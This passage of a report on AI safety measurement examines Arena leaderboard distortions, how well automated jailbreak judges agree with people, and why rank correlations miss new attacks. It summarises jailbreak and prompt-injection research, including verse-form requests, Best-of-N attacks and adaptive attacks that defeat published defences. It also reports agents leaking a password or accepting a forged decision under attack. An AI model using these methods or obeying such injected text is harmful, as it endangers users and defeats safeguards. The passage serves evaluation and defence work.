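ChatGPT's users give a thumbs rating to a single answer from a product they know, while Arena's voters compare two anonymous answers, so the case doesn't prove that the flattering version would have done well on Arena. But both methods record immediate reactions, and the harm from flattery may come much later. The case also fits Berenstein's suggestion that Arena's voters prefer models that don't contradict them.

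### Which models get ranked, and how often they appear

A ranking can also shift for reasons unrelated to the models' quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points too high through luck. New votes after the release would gradually remove this advantage. If the versions really differ, though, the developer can keep the one voters like best, and that advantage will last.

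Companies that can afford many trial versions can probably also afford more safety work. Selective submission might therefore raise the correlation between safety scores and Arena rankings without making any model safer.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena included proprietary models in more battles than open ones and retired fewer of them. The extra battles can give proprietary developers more data on what visitors ask for and prefer.

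Retiring models from Arena causes a further problem, because a retired model's position relative to newer ones depends on old votes about old prompts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports an argument by Singh and colleagues that such comparisons stop reflecting current performance as prompts change and models disappear. A laboratory can reduce this problem by comparing safety scores only among models that were on Arena at the same time.

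### Rigged votes and close races

A determined voter can often work out which model wrote an anonymous answer, and then vote for a favourite whenever it appears. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to alter the ranking. They worked with Arena's developers on defences that make such an attack harder.

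Arena's early method for detecting suspicious voters was not very sensitive. Chiang and colleagues compared each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagged visitors whose choices were improbable. They tested the method on 25 normal visitors and 25 whose prompts were obviously repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" typed a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 suspicious visitors and wrongly flagged one normal visitor. Cheats who asked sensible questions could be harder to spot.

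Jenny Huang and colleagues (2026) found that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first, even when nobody cheats. They looked for the votes whose removal would matter most, so the result describes a worst case, not the usual effect of losing a few votes at random.

A change at the top of Arena matters much less to a laboratory that compares whole rankings than to the company that loses first place. If the top two models on Arena swap places in a list of 20, the Spearman correlation with a safety ranking changes by at most 0.03. In a list of nine, it can change by up to 0.13, but only if the two models are at opposite ends of the safety ranking.

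### Voters who became harder to please

Voters' standards can change even if the models don't. Chen and colleagues looked for such a change in Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only fixed versions of models, such as dated releases from OpenAI and Anthropic and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 model pairs.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% for the group as a whole.

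Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length. A change in who voted doesn't fully explain it either. Arena's data identify voters by network address, and votes from the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher, from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as they got used to better models, but the data can't show whether voters demanded more or just noticed more flaws.

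Judgments of which answer was better held steady in 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. That share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months of 2023, but those months had few votes and only a small set of early models. The data end in August 2024, before the site became a company and changed how it collects some votes, so they can't show whether the ranking has been equally steady since.

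Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as a tie when they calculate ratings, so more of these votes can shrink the gap between two models' scores without changing their order. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 64% of all votes pick a winner, the stronger model leads by about 75 points, but if only 50% do, it leads by about 58. A Spearman correlation would not change, but a correlation calculated from the scores themselves could.

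"Both are bad" is the only absolute verdict Arena voters can give, but it is an unreliable sign of unacceptable answers because voters' standards change. Across all battles, these votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though models had improved so much that a typical August 2024 model would be expected to score 78% against a typical May 2023 model.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using other unchanged models as a reference. For 18 frequently judged models, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After they subtracted the monthly changes measured on pairs that didn't include the model being assessed, the average fell to 0.19. A laboratory that has people label answers as harmful year after year could check for a similar drift by including some of the same answers each time.

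## Do automated judges agree with people about what is harmful?

An automated safety score summarises thousands of verdicts, most of which nobody has checked. The direct way to check them is to have people label some of the same answers and measure how often they agree with the judge. Arena votes can't replace this check, because they are about different answers and record preference, not harm. Comparing labels on the same answers also shows which mistakes the judge makes and for which target models, and a safety ranking can depend heavily on both.

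### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose that people and a judge both read 100 answers that one target model gave under attack, and people find half of them harmful.

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| People say harmless | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 80 of the 100 answers, so its accuracy is 80%. Its recall, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, 45/50, or 0.90. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful, 15/50, or 0.30. These false positives are failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. Its precision is the share of its harmful verdicts that are correct, 45/60, or 0.75.

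This judge reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, although people's labels put it at 50%. To get the general rule for one answer per goal, let α be the true success rate. A share α of the answers is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α are harmless, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula, which is part of their measurement framework, to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. The first is the model in the table, with an expected ASR of 0.60. The second also has a true success rate of 0.5, but the judge has a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on its answers, so its expected ASR is 0.38 + 0.08, or 0.46. The second model therefore appears 14 percentage points safer. A tester who checked only the judge's accuracy would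 miss the problem, because the judge is right 80% of the time on both models.

False positives matter most when the targets are safe. If only 2% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the measured ASR will be about 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the counted successes will be false (a precision of 0.27). The same judge would have a precision of 0.95 on a model that gives harmful answers half the time. A precision measured on one model's answers therefore doesn't carry over to another model's.

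### What the favourable studies found

Early judges often counted an attack as successful if the model simply didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When they tried it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The judge they built, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal, then how specific and how convincing it is:

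score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful therefore scores about as low as a refusal.

To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to grade 1,361 answers. The answers came from four models, which were given 60 harmful prompts using 17 jailbreak methods. They then ranked the jailbreaks by how well they worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the human grades and according to each automated judge. StrongREJECT's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.846 with the human ranking, and a smaller version that researchers can run on their own computers reached 0.900. A classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark reached 0.819, while the correlations for the six older judges ranged from −0.39 to 0.25.

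With 17 methods, the 95% interval around 0.846 runs from about 0.56 to 0.95, so the order of the three best judges is uncertain. The study also ranked attacks on a single model, whereas a safety score ranks models under the same attacks. If one model's style causes a judge to misclassify its responses, the error recurs for every attack on that model. This may barely affect a ranking of attacks but can badly distort a ranking of models.

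More recent judges also do well on mixed sets of answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled sets. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 answers in one set and 95.2% of the 330 in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The designers of JADES made the first set, so both may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as success. But JADES also came first on the second set, which the designers of a rival judge had made.

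That second set leaves out refusals, and people marked only 73 of its 330 answers as successful attacks, so calling every answer harmless would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was not much better, with an accuracy of 85.5%. Its precision was 64.7%, meaning that people judged more than a third of the attacks it counted as successes to be failures.

Agreement can be very high when success leaves evidence that a program can check. *LITMUS* (2026) tests agents working in real operating systems, where the judge can compare the state of the computer before and after an attack. On 351 cases, its verdicts on what had happened to the computer had a Cohen's kappa of 0.960 with people's, and its verdicts on what the agents had written had a kappa of 0.918. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.)

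### How far people agree with each other

Written answers leave more room for disagreement. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted answers to attacks into five levels, from full compliance to no usable response. Two people who labelled the same 50 answers had a kappa of only 0.56 on whether an answer fully complied. The automated judge, GPT-5.2, had a kappa of 0.61 with human labels on a separate sample of 140. So some of a judge's apparent errors are answers that another person might have labelled the same way as the judge.

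Counting partial compliance as a successful attack can also change the ranking of models. Under an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o had nearly equal attack success rates, 27% and 28%, when only full compliance counted. When partial compliance also counted, the rates were 83% and 73%. The answers were the same in both comparisons, so the tester has to decide in advance which kind of answer counts as harm.

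Wang and colleagues also show how a sample's composition changes the figures. They oversampled answers that the judge had marked as fully or partly compliant, because a random sample would have contained mostly refusals. People agreed with only 58% of the judge's verdicts of full compliance. After the researchers reweighted the sample to match the real mix of verdicts, the judge's accuracy on full compliance was 98%, but its precision was still 58%. Accuracy was so high because the judge marked few answers in the real mix as fully compliant.

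### Near chance on the answers that matter

The least favourable result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026), which used 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests and five methods. One method repeated the plain request, two searched for strings of odd characters, and one used a second model to rewrite the prompt. The fifth, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request.

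People graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, as long as the model had complied with the request. Schwinn and colleagues then tested four judges on 2,746 of the answers, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the judges' threshold for harm didn't solve the problem.

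These accuracies cover only answers that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, because the team wanted to save labelling effort. This selection removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly marked as harmful. Suppose a test produces 900 refusals and 100 answers that StrongREJECT marks as harmful. A second judge that is right about 99% of the refusals and 55% of the other answers has an overall accuracy of about 95%, so it could do very well in a study like Mu's and still perform near chance in this one.

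The sample also provides no information about harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. It is also unclear how many of the labelled answers were harmful, because the paper gives the number as 1,437 and the share as 78%, but 1,437 is only 22% of 6,642. Still, the result is a serious problem for attack success rates, because every success they count is an answer that a judge has flagged.

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks shown, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. Best-of-N makes many attempts at each goal, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, and a single flagged answer counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. The attack can then appear to succeed against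 a model that never gave a harmful answer.

### The same answers, four success rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, June 2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with the majority human label on 596 answers, each labelled by three people for HarmBench. Nobody had filtered these answers through another judge. One of the four judges was the HarmBench classifier, which was trained for this task. The others were small general chat models instructed to act as judges. The published figures imply that people found about 270 of the answers (45%) harmful. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows the ASR that each judge would report.

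| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision but misses more than four fifths of the harmful answers. A laboratory that used it as a judge would report that attacks rarely succeed, and people who spot-checked the few answers it flagged would agree that nearly all of them were harmful. The laboratory would notice the low recall only if someone also read the answers that the judge had marked harmless.

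The audit doesn't show that language models in general make bad judges. The three it tested were small, and Gao didn't adjust the instructions to suit them, which may explain part of the low recall. HarmBench's developers also built this set to validate their own classifier, so it may favour that classifier. But a tester who picks a cheap open model and writes a short instruction for it is doing roughly what the audit did. Many judges also change their verdict when someone adds harmless wording around an answer without changing its harmful content.

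### One judge, different errors for different models

A judge with the same error rates on every target can give wrong ASRs and still rank the models correctly. As long as its recall is above its false positive rate, the expected ASR rises whenever the true success rate does. The ranking can go wrong when the error rates depend on the target, as they seem to in *MultiBreak* (2026), where two judges scored five targets on the same attacks. One judge was Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to spot unsafe text, and the other was a GPT model from OpenAI.

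People then labelled a subsample of the answers for each target. The published agreement figures are consistent with 149 answers per target, and they allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful answers each judge caught.

| Target | ASR by Llama Guard | ASR by GPT judge | Recall of Llama Guard | Recall of GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 81% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 81% | 9% |
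| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 78% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 91% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 76% | 89% |

DeepSeek-7B is the least safe of the five models according to Llama Guard and the safest according to the GPT judge. The two judges' rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.70, so whatever Arena's order for these models, at least one of the two safety rankings must have a correlation below 0.39 with it. A laboratory could therefore find that its safety test agrees or disagrees with Arena depending only on which judge it uses.

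Based on the human labels, the GPT judge seems to have ranked DeepSeek-7B safest mainly because it missed harmful answers. People found about 90% of that model's sampled answers harmful. The exact recall figures are less certain, because the GPT judge flagged a much smaller share of DeepSeek-7B's answers in the subsample than in the full test. The paper also calls the judge GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another.

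Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar reversal in an earlier jailbreak study. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate (ASR) of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, but a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. According to the same study, its judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harm, and this rarely happened with other models.

### Why a panel can be wrong together

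Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce these problems if the judges' errors are independent. If three judges each err independently on 20% of answers, the majority is wrong on only about 10%. If all three err on the same answers, the majority is still wrong on 20%, even though the judges agree perfectly.

Schwinn and colleagues found that judges make some of the same mistakes. They tested each judge on answers that at most one of the other judges had got right. On answers that all the others got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. For some harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people. A possible explanation is that the judges learned from similar examples of harm.

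*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese safety tests, found that automated judges missed most of the unsafe answers to two attacks based on acrostics. The study ran seven judges on 35,508 answers. Models helped produce the reference labels, and experts audited samples of them. The two acrostic attacks drew more unsafe answers from the tested models than any other attack. The judges each caught between 1% and 14% of the unsafe answers to one of them, and between 1% and 26% for the other. A majority vote of the judges would have missed more than half of the unsafe answers to each attack.

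Agreement between judges can also be high because the sample is easy. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, a safety classifier from a different family of models. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 answers to direct requests, most of which were refusals. They agreed on only 62% of 290 answers from multi-turn attacks when GPT-5.2's verdicts counted as harmful only for full compliance. WildGuard also counts partial compliance as harmful, which explains much of the difference. Agreement rose to 78% when GPT-5.2's verdicts of partial compliance were counted too.

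Disagreement among automated judgments is a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers, most of them chosen because the automated grader had been inconsistent or had given no verdict. On the 341 answers where the grader's five judgments had split, its final verdict agreed with the person's no better than chance. Across the whole sample, it identified 69% of the answers the person judged harmful, so it understated the attacks' success there. A tester with a small budget for human labels can learn a lot from labelling split answers, but also needs to label a random sample of unanimous ones to find errors that all the judges share.

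### Reporting and correcting the errors

Before correcting a score, a tester can make the judge's task clearer. *GuidedBench* (Ruixuan Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for each harmful question, with an average of 4.3 pieces of information that a successful answer should contain, so the judge only has to look for those. This cut the variance between different judge models by at least 76%. Lower variance makes the scores more reliable, but they are valid only if the checklists list the information that makes an answer harmful.

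Attacks with reported success rates above 90% scored about 30% at most on this benchmark. The drop is partly because the benchmark scores each answer by the share of a checklist it fulfils, rather than as a success or a failure. An attack that always produced 30% of the useful information would score 30%, even though a more lenient judge might count every answer as a success.

The judge's remaining errors need to be measured separately for each target. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Red-teamers from FAR.AI labelled 600 attempts on four models from different developers. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. The automated system agreed with the final human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. It counts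 an attack as successful only if the answer passes three checks, which may explain why misses are much more common than false alarms.

The judge's miss rates were similar for the two models that attacks succeeded against most often, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3, so the judge is unlikely to explain a large difference in their ASRs. Attacks on the other two models rarely succeeded, which leaves few cases from which to estimate a miss rate. The 89.0% agreement may also be slightly too high. The team re-examined only the cases where people and the judge disagreed, so relabelling could only raise the agreement.

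A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct the ASR. Gao multiplies it by the judge's precision to remove the false successes, as do Schwinn and colleagues. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's audit, this turns 53% into 44%, close to the 45% that people found. The correction doesn't add back harm that the judge missed, so Qwen2.5-7B's 8% stays at about 8%.

For the two equally safe models with expected ASRs of 0.60 and 0.46, multiplying by precision gives 0.45 and 0.38. The gap is half as wide, but the models still look different because the judge misses more of the second one's harmful answers. Dividing by recall as well gives 0.50 for both. The same result comes from solving the expected-ASR formula for α:

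α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first model this is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), and for the second it is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16).

The correction divides by 0.6, which makes the random error in the ASR about 1.7 times as large, and the estimates of TPR and FPR add errors of their own. For a judge near chance, TPR and FPR are almost equal, so the formula divides by nearly zero and the result is useless. TPR and FPR also have to be measured on the same target and the same kind of attack as the ASR, since both affect how often the judge is wrong.

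An ASR of 40% would correspond to a true rate of about 51% at the error rates that Timm and colleagues report. The correction also matters for any fixed threshold. On their leaderboard, they call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one area of misuse. An attack that really worked on 90% of the goals would have an expected score of about 69% and would usually miss that threshold, so the leaderboard probably undercounts universal attacks.

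Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal, instead of stopping at the first, when one success among many answers is enough to count the goal as achieved. If 30% of the answers a judge flags are harmful (a precision of 0.3), the chance that at least one of five flagged answers is harmful is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Answers to the same goal often resemble each other, so the real gain will be smaller, and a judge that misinterprets the goal may be wrong about all five.

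Schwinn and colleagues also offer a set of 41 requests on which judges are more often right, with an average accuracy of 70%. Using only those requests would make scores more trustworthy for the harms they cover, but it would leave out the harms that are hardest to judge, and a model could be weak on those.

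## Would a high correlation warn of a new kind of attack?

Even with a perfect judge, a safety score covers only the attacks in the test. People who misuse models keep inventing others, so a laboratory about to release a model also wants to know how it will hold up against new kinds of attack. A high correlation with Arena may not warn of such an attack, because the correlation may stay high even when the attack defeats every model in the ranking.

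### Failures that barely change the correlation

The Spearman formula uses only differences in rank, so it ignores how high the attack success rates (ASRs) are. Suppose 20 models have ASRs of around 1% and are ranked for safety in the same order as on Arena. Someone then finds an attack that works about 90% of the time on all of them, though slightly less often on the safer ones. Every model is now easy to misuse, but the correlation is still 1 because the order hasn't changed.

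A new attack might instead work on only one model. If the safest of the 20 drops to tenth place, its rank differs from its Arena rank by 9, which adds 81 to the sum of squared differences. The nine models that overtake it each move up one place and add 1. The sum is 90, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 90) / (20 × 399) = 0.93

This correlation is higher than the 0.917 that Auto-Arena reported as strong agreement. If the model drops from first place to last, the sum is 361 + 19 = 380, and the correlation is still 0.71. Yet customers may have chosen this model for sensitive work because it ranked as the safest.

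The two examples show two ways a weakness can be spread among models. If all models share it, an attack on it raises every ASR and may not change the order, and if only one model has it, only one rank changes much. The correlation falls sharply only when an attack reorders many models. Both examples also assume that someone has already added the new attack to the test and recalculated the correlation. A correlation published before anyone discovered the attack doesn't include any results for it.

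### Averages and worst cases

A safety score is usually an average over the attacks in the test, and an Arena score summarises votes on whatever visitors chose to ask. Both are samples of what people have already tried. An attacker has no reason to use an average attack, and will look for the one that works best on the chosen target. For a test with *k* attacks, the two quantities are

average case = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₖ) / k

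worst case = the largest of ASR₁, ASR₂, …, ASRₖ

Adding an attack to the test can move the average result up or down, but it can only make the worst result worse or leave it unchanged. An attacker who isn't limited to the tested attacks could therefore do at least as much as the worst result shows.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can resist most attacks and still be very vulnerable to a few. The study used language models to turn published jailbreak papers into working code, then ran 30 attacks on ten target models with the same requests and the same judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most resistant on average, with a mean ASR of 9%. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but one worked 82% of the time and another 51%. Without those two attacks, its mean would have been 5%, and the other 28 results would not have revealed the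 weakness.

An average also changes little when someone does add a new attack. If a 31st attack worked every time on GPT-OSS-120B, the model's mean ASR would rise only from 9% to 12%. GPT-5.1 had a mean of 29.5%, about 20 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B's current mean. When each model faces the most effective of the 30 attacks against it, the gap is only 12 points, 82% against 94%.

Which model looks safest can depend on the attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 small models, the kind that can run on a phone, with 12 attack methods. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the second-lowest ASR under one method, at 8%, but the highest under two others, at 87% and 93%. A laboratory that tested only the first method would have ranked it near the top for safety, and comparing that ranking with Arena's would not have shown how the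 model would do against the other two.

### When the form of the request is new

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, late 2025) reported that many models give harmful answers when the request is in verse. The researchers tested 25 models from nine developers. Twenty poems they wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average. They also had a model convert 1,200 prompts from an existing safety benchmark into verse, and these succeeded about 43% of the time, far more often than the prose originals.

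The converted prompts contained the same requests as the benchmark, so a laboratory could have had results for all 1,200 requests and still not known about the problem. The effect fell somewhere between the two invented examples. It appeared across developers, but some developers' models complied more than 90% of the time, so others must have been well below the average of 62%.

A model can do well on known attacks for a reason that gives no protection against new ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on plain harmful requests, then on the same requests inside known kinds of jailbreak. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The average rise was about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models, which implies that it was about zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers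 under attack.

Maple and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that these models recognise what a jailbreak looks like and refuse the prompt whatever it asks for. If so, they would lose this advantage when the jailbreak looked different. The result could also be due to the judge, or to the models failing to understand the altered prompts. Maple and colleagues treat safety on plain requests and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties, and say their benchmark covers only known classes of attack.

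*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety filters, separate models that screen text for harmful content, on both public benchmark prompts and novel ones. One filter's accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the novel prompts, while another's was only 6.5 points lower. The filter with the best benchmark score was therefore not necessarily the best against new attacks. The study suggests that filters may have learned the style of the public prompts, or even the prompts themselves, during training.

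### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is the most extensive test of this kind. It tested 12 published defences, most with reported ASRs near zero. Some protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user.

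The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general attack programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence based on feedback from earlier attempts. For each defence, they chose the automated method that seemed most likely to work and gave it a large computing budget. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the automated judge.

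Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of the 12 defences. Two defences that let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones, and a third went from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters tested still failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated adaptive attack succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

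Nasr and colleagues stress that existing methods were enough once someone applied them carefully to a particular defence. They also observe that defences with near-zero ASRs on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with novel attacks, perhaps because their designers tuned them to those benchmarks.

These figures are worst cases. The contestants' perfect record means that at least one of several hundred people succeeded in each scenario, so a typical attacker would do much worse. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and didn't measure how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so their results don't rank the defences. But the ranking hardly matters, because most scores rose from near zero to above 90%, and a buyer who knew only the order of the defences would have had no warning of that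 rise.

Newer models show the same contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of attack and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed. A family of fixed attacks almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, while adaptive attacks worked best on both.

### One attempt or fifteen

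An attacker who can't adapt to a whole defence can still learn from refusals. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this helps. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a job, such as sorting support tickets or reviewing a scientific paper, and an attacker controls one of the texts the model reads. Three models served as both attacker and target. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and had access to everything from earlier rounds, while the target started afresh each time.

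The middle two columns of the table come from the same 945 battles, scored after the first round and after the last. The final two columns show follow-up tests of two scenarios, with 60 battles for each target. In one, the attacker tried to get a password that a previous user had left in the model's context. In the other, the attacker tried to get a paper accepted by faking an official decision.

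| Target | ASR after 1 round | ASR after up to 15 rounds | Gave away the password | Accepted the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 6 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

If testing had stopped after one round, three models would have looked almost perfectly safe, and two of them would have tied. The ASRs were still rising at round 15, so the higher figures also depend on when testing stopped.

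More attempts raise an ASR by luck alone, so Jain and colleagues also tested attackers that had 15 attempts but no memory of earlier ones. On three scenarios, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without it won none. In this experiment, learning from the target mattered much more than the number of attempts.

With enough attempts, though, an attacker can succeed without learning anything. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models thousands of randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered, and to 78% after 10,000 altered copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%. The two models stayed in the same order, as in the first invented example, but their initial order depended on a single request, since 0.6% of 159 is about one.

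Even an unaltered prompt can give very different results. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible scores across ten tries.

The evidence on longer conversations, as distinct from repeated attempts, is mixed. *MultiBreak* compared conversations with single prompts that had the same harmful goals, and found that the conversations succeeded more often and that extra turns helped. It grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so they had probably already worked on some model, which may have given them an advantage.

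*APort Vault* (2026) tests whether attackers can get AI agents to make payments without permission. It found that multi-turn conversation made one family of attacks much more successful but had very little effect on the others. Attacks based on forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The other five families together succeeded 9 times in about 34,500 single-turn attempts and 18 times in about 32,700 multi-turn attempts. An average over all six families would make it seem that conversation helps attackers in general, when nearly all of the effect came from forged receipts.

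Jain and colleagues found that continuing a conversation can make an attack harder. In three scenarios, attacks succeeded 31% of the time against targets that kept the earlier rounds in context, compared with 57% against targets that started fresh each round. A tester therefore needs to try both arrangements to know which is the worse case.

### How far models share weaknesses

Testers could anticipate some of a new model's failures if it failed on the same attacks as models they had already tested. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026) studied this in an unusually controlled experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Chang and colleagues used 25 collections of pretraining text. For each, they took three models that differed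 only in the random choices made during pretraining, then gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

This produced 150 models. Each gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the failure rates matched across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. They also looked at jailbreaks that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, and at how often an attack template that led another by 10 to 20 points on one model fell behind it on the second.

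| What the two models share | Correlation of failures across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the second model | Leads between templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same text, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Two models from the same pretraining run have nearly the same weaknesses. Models from separate runs on the same text are much less alike, and changing the text as well reduces the similarity only slightly more. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. A company that retrains a model from scratch with the same recipe therefore needs to test it again, because the old results depend more on the particular run than on the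 recipe.

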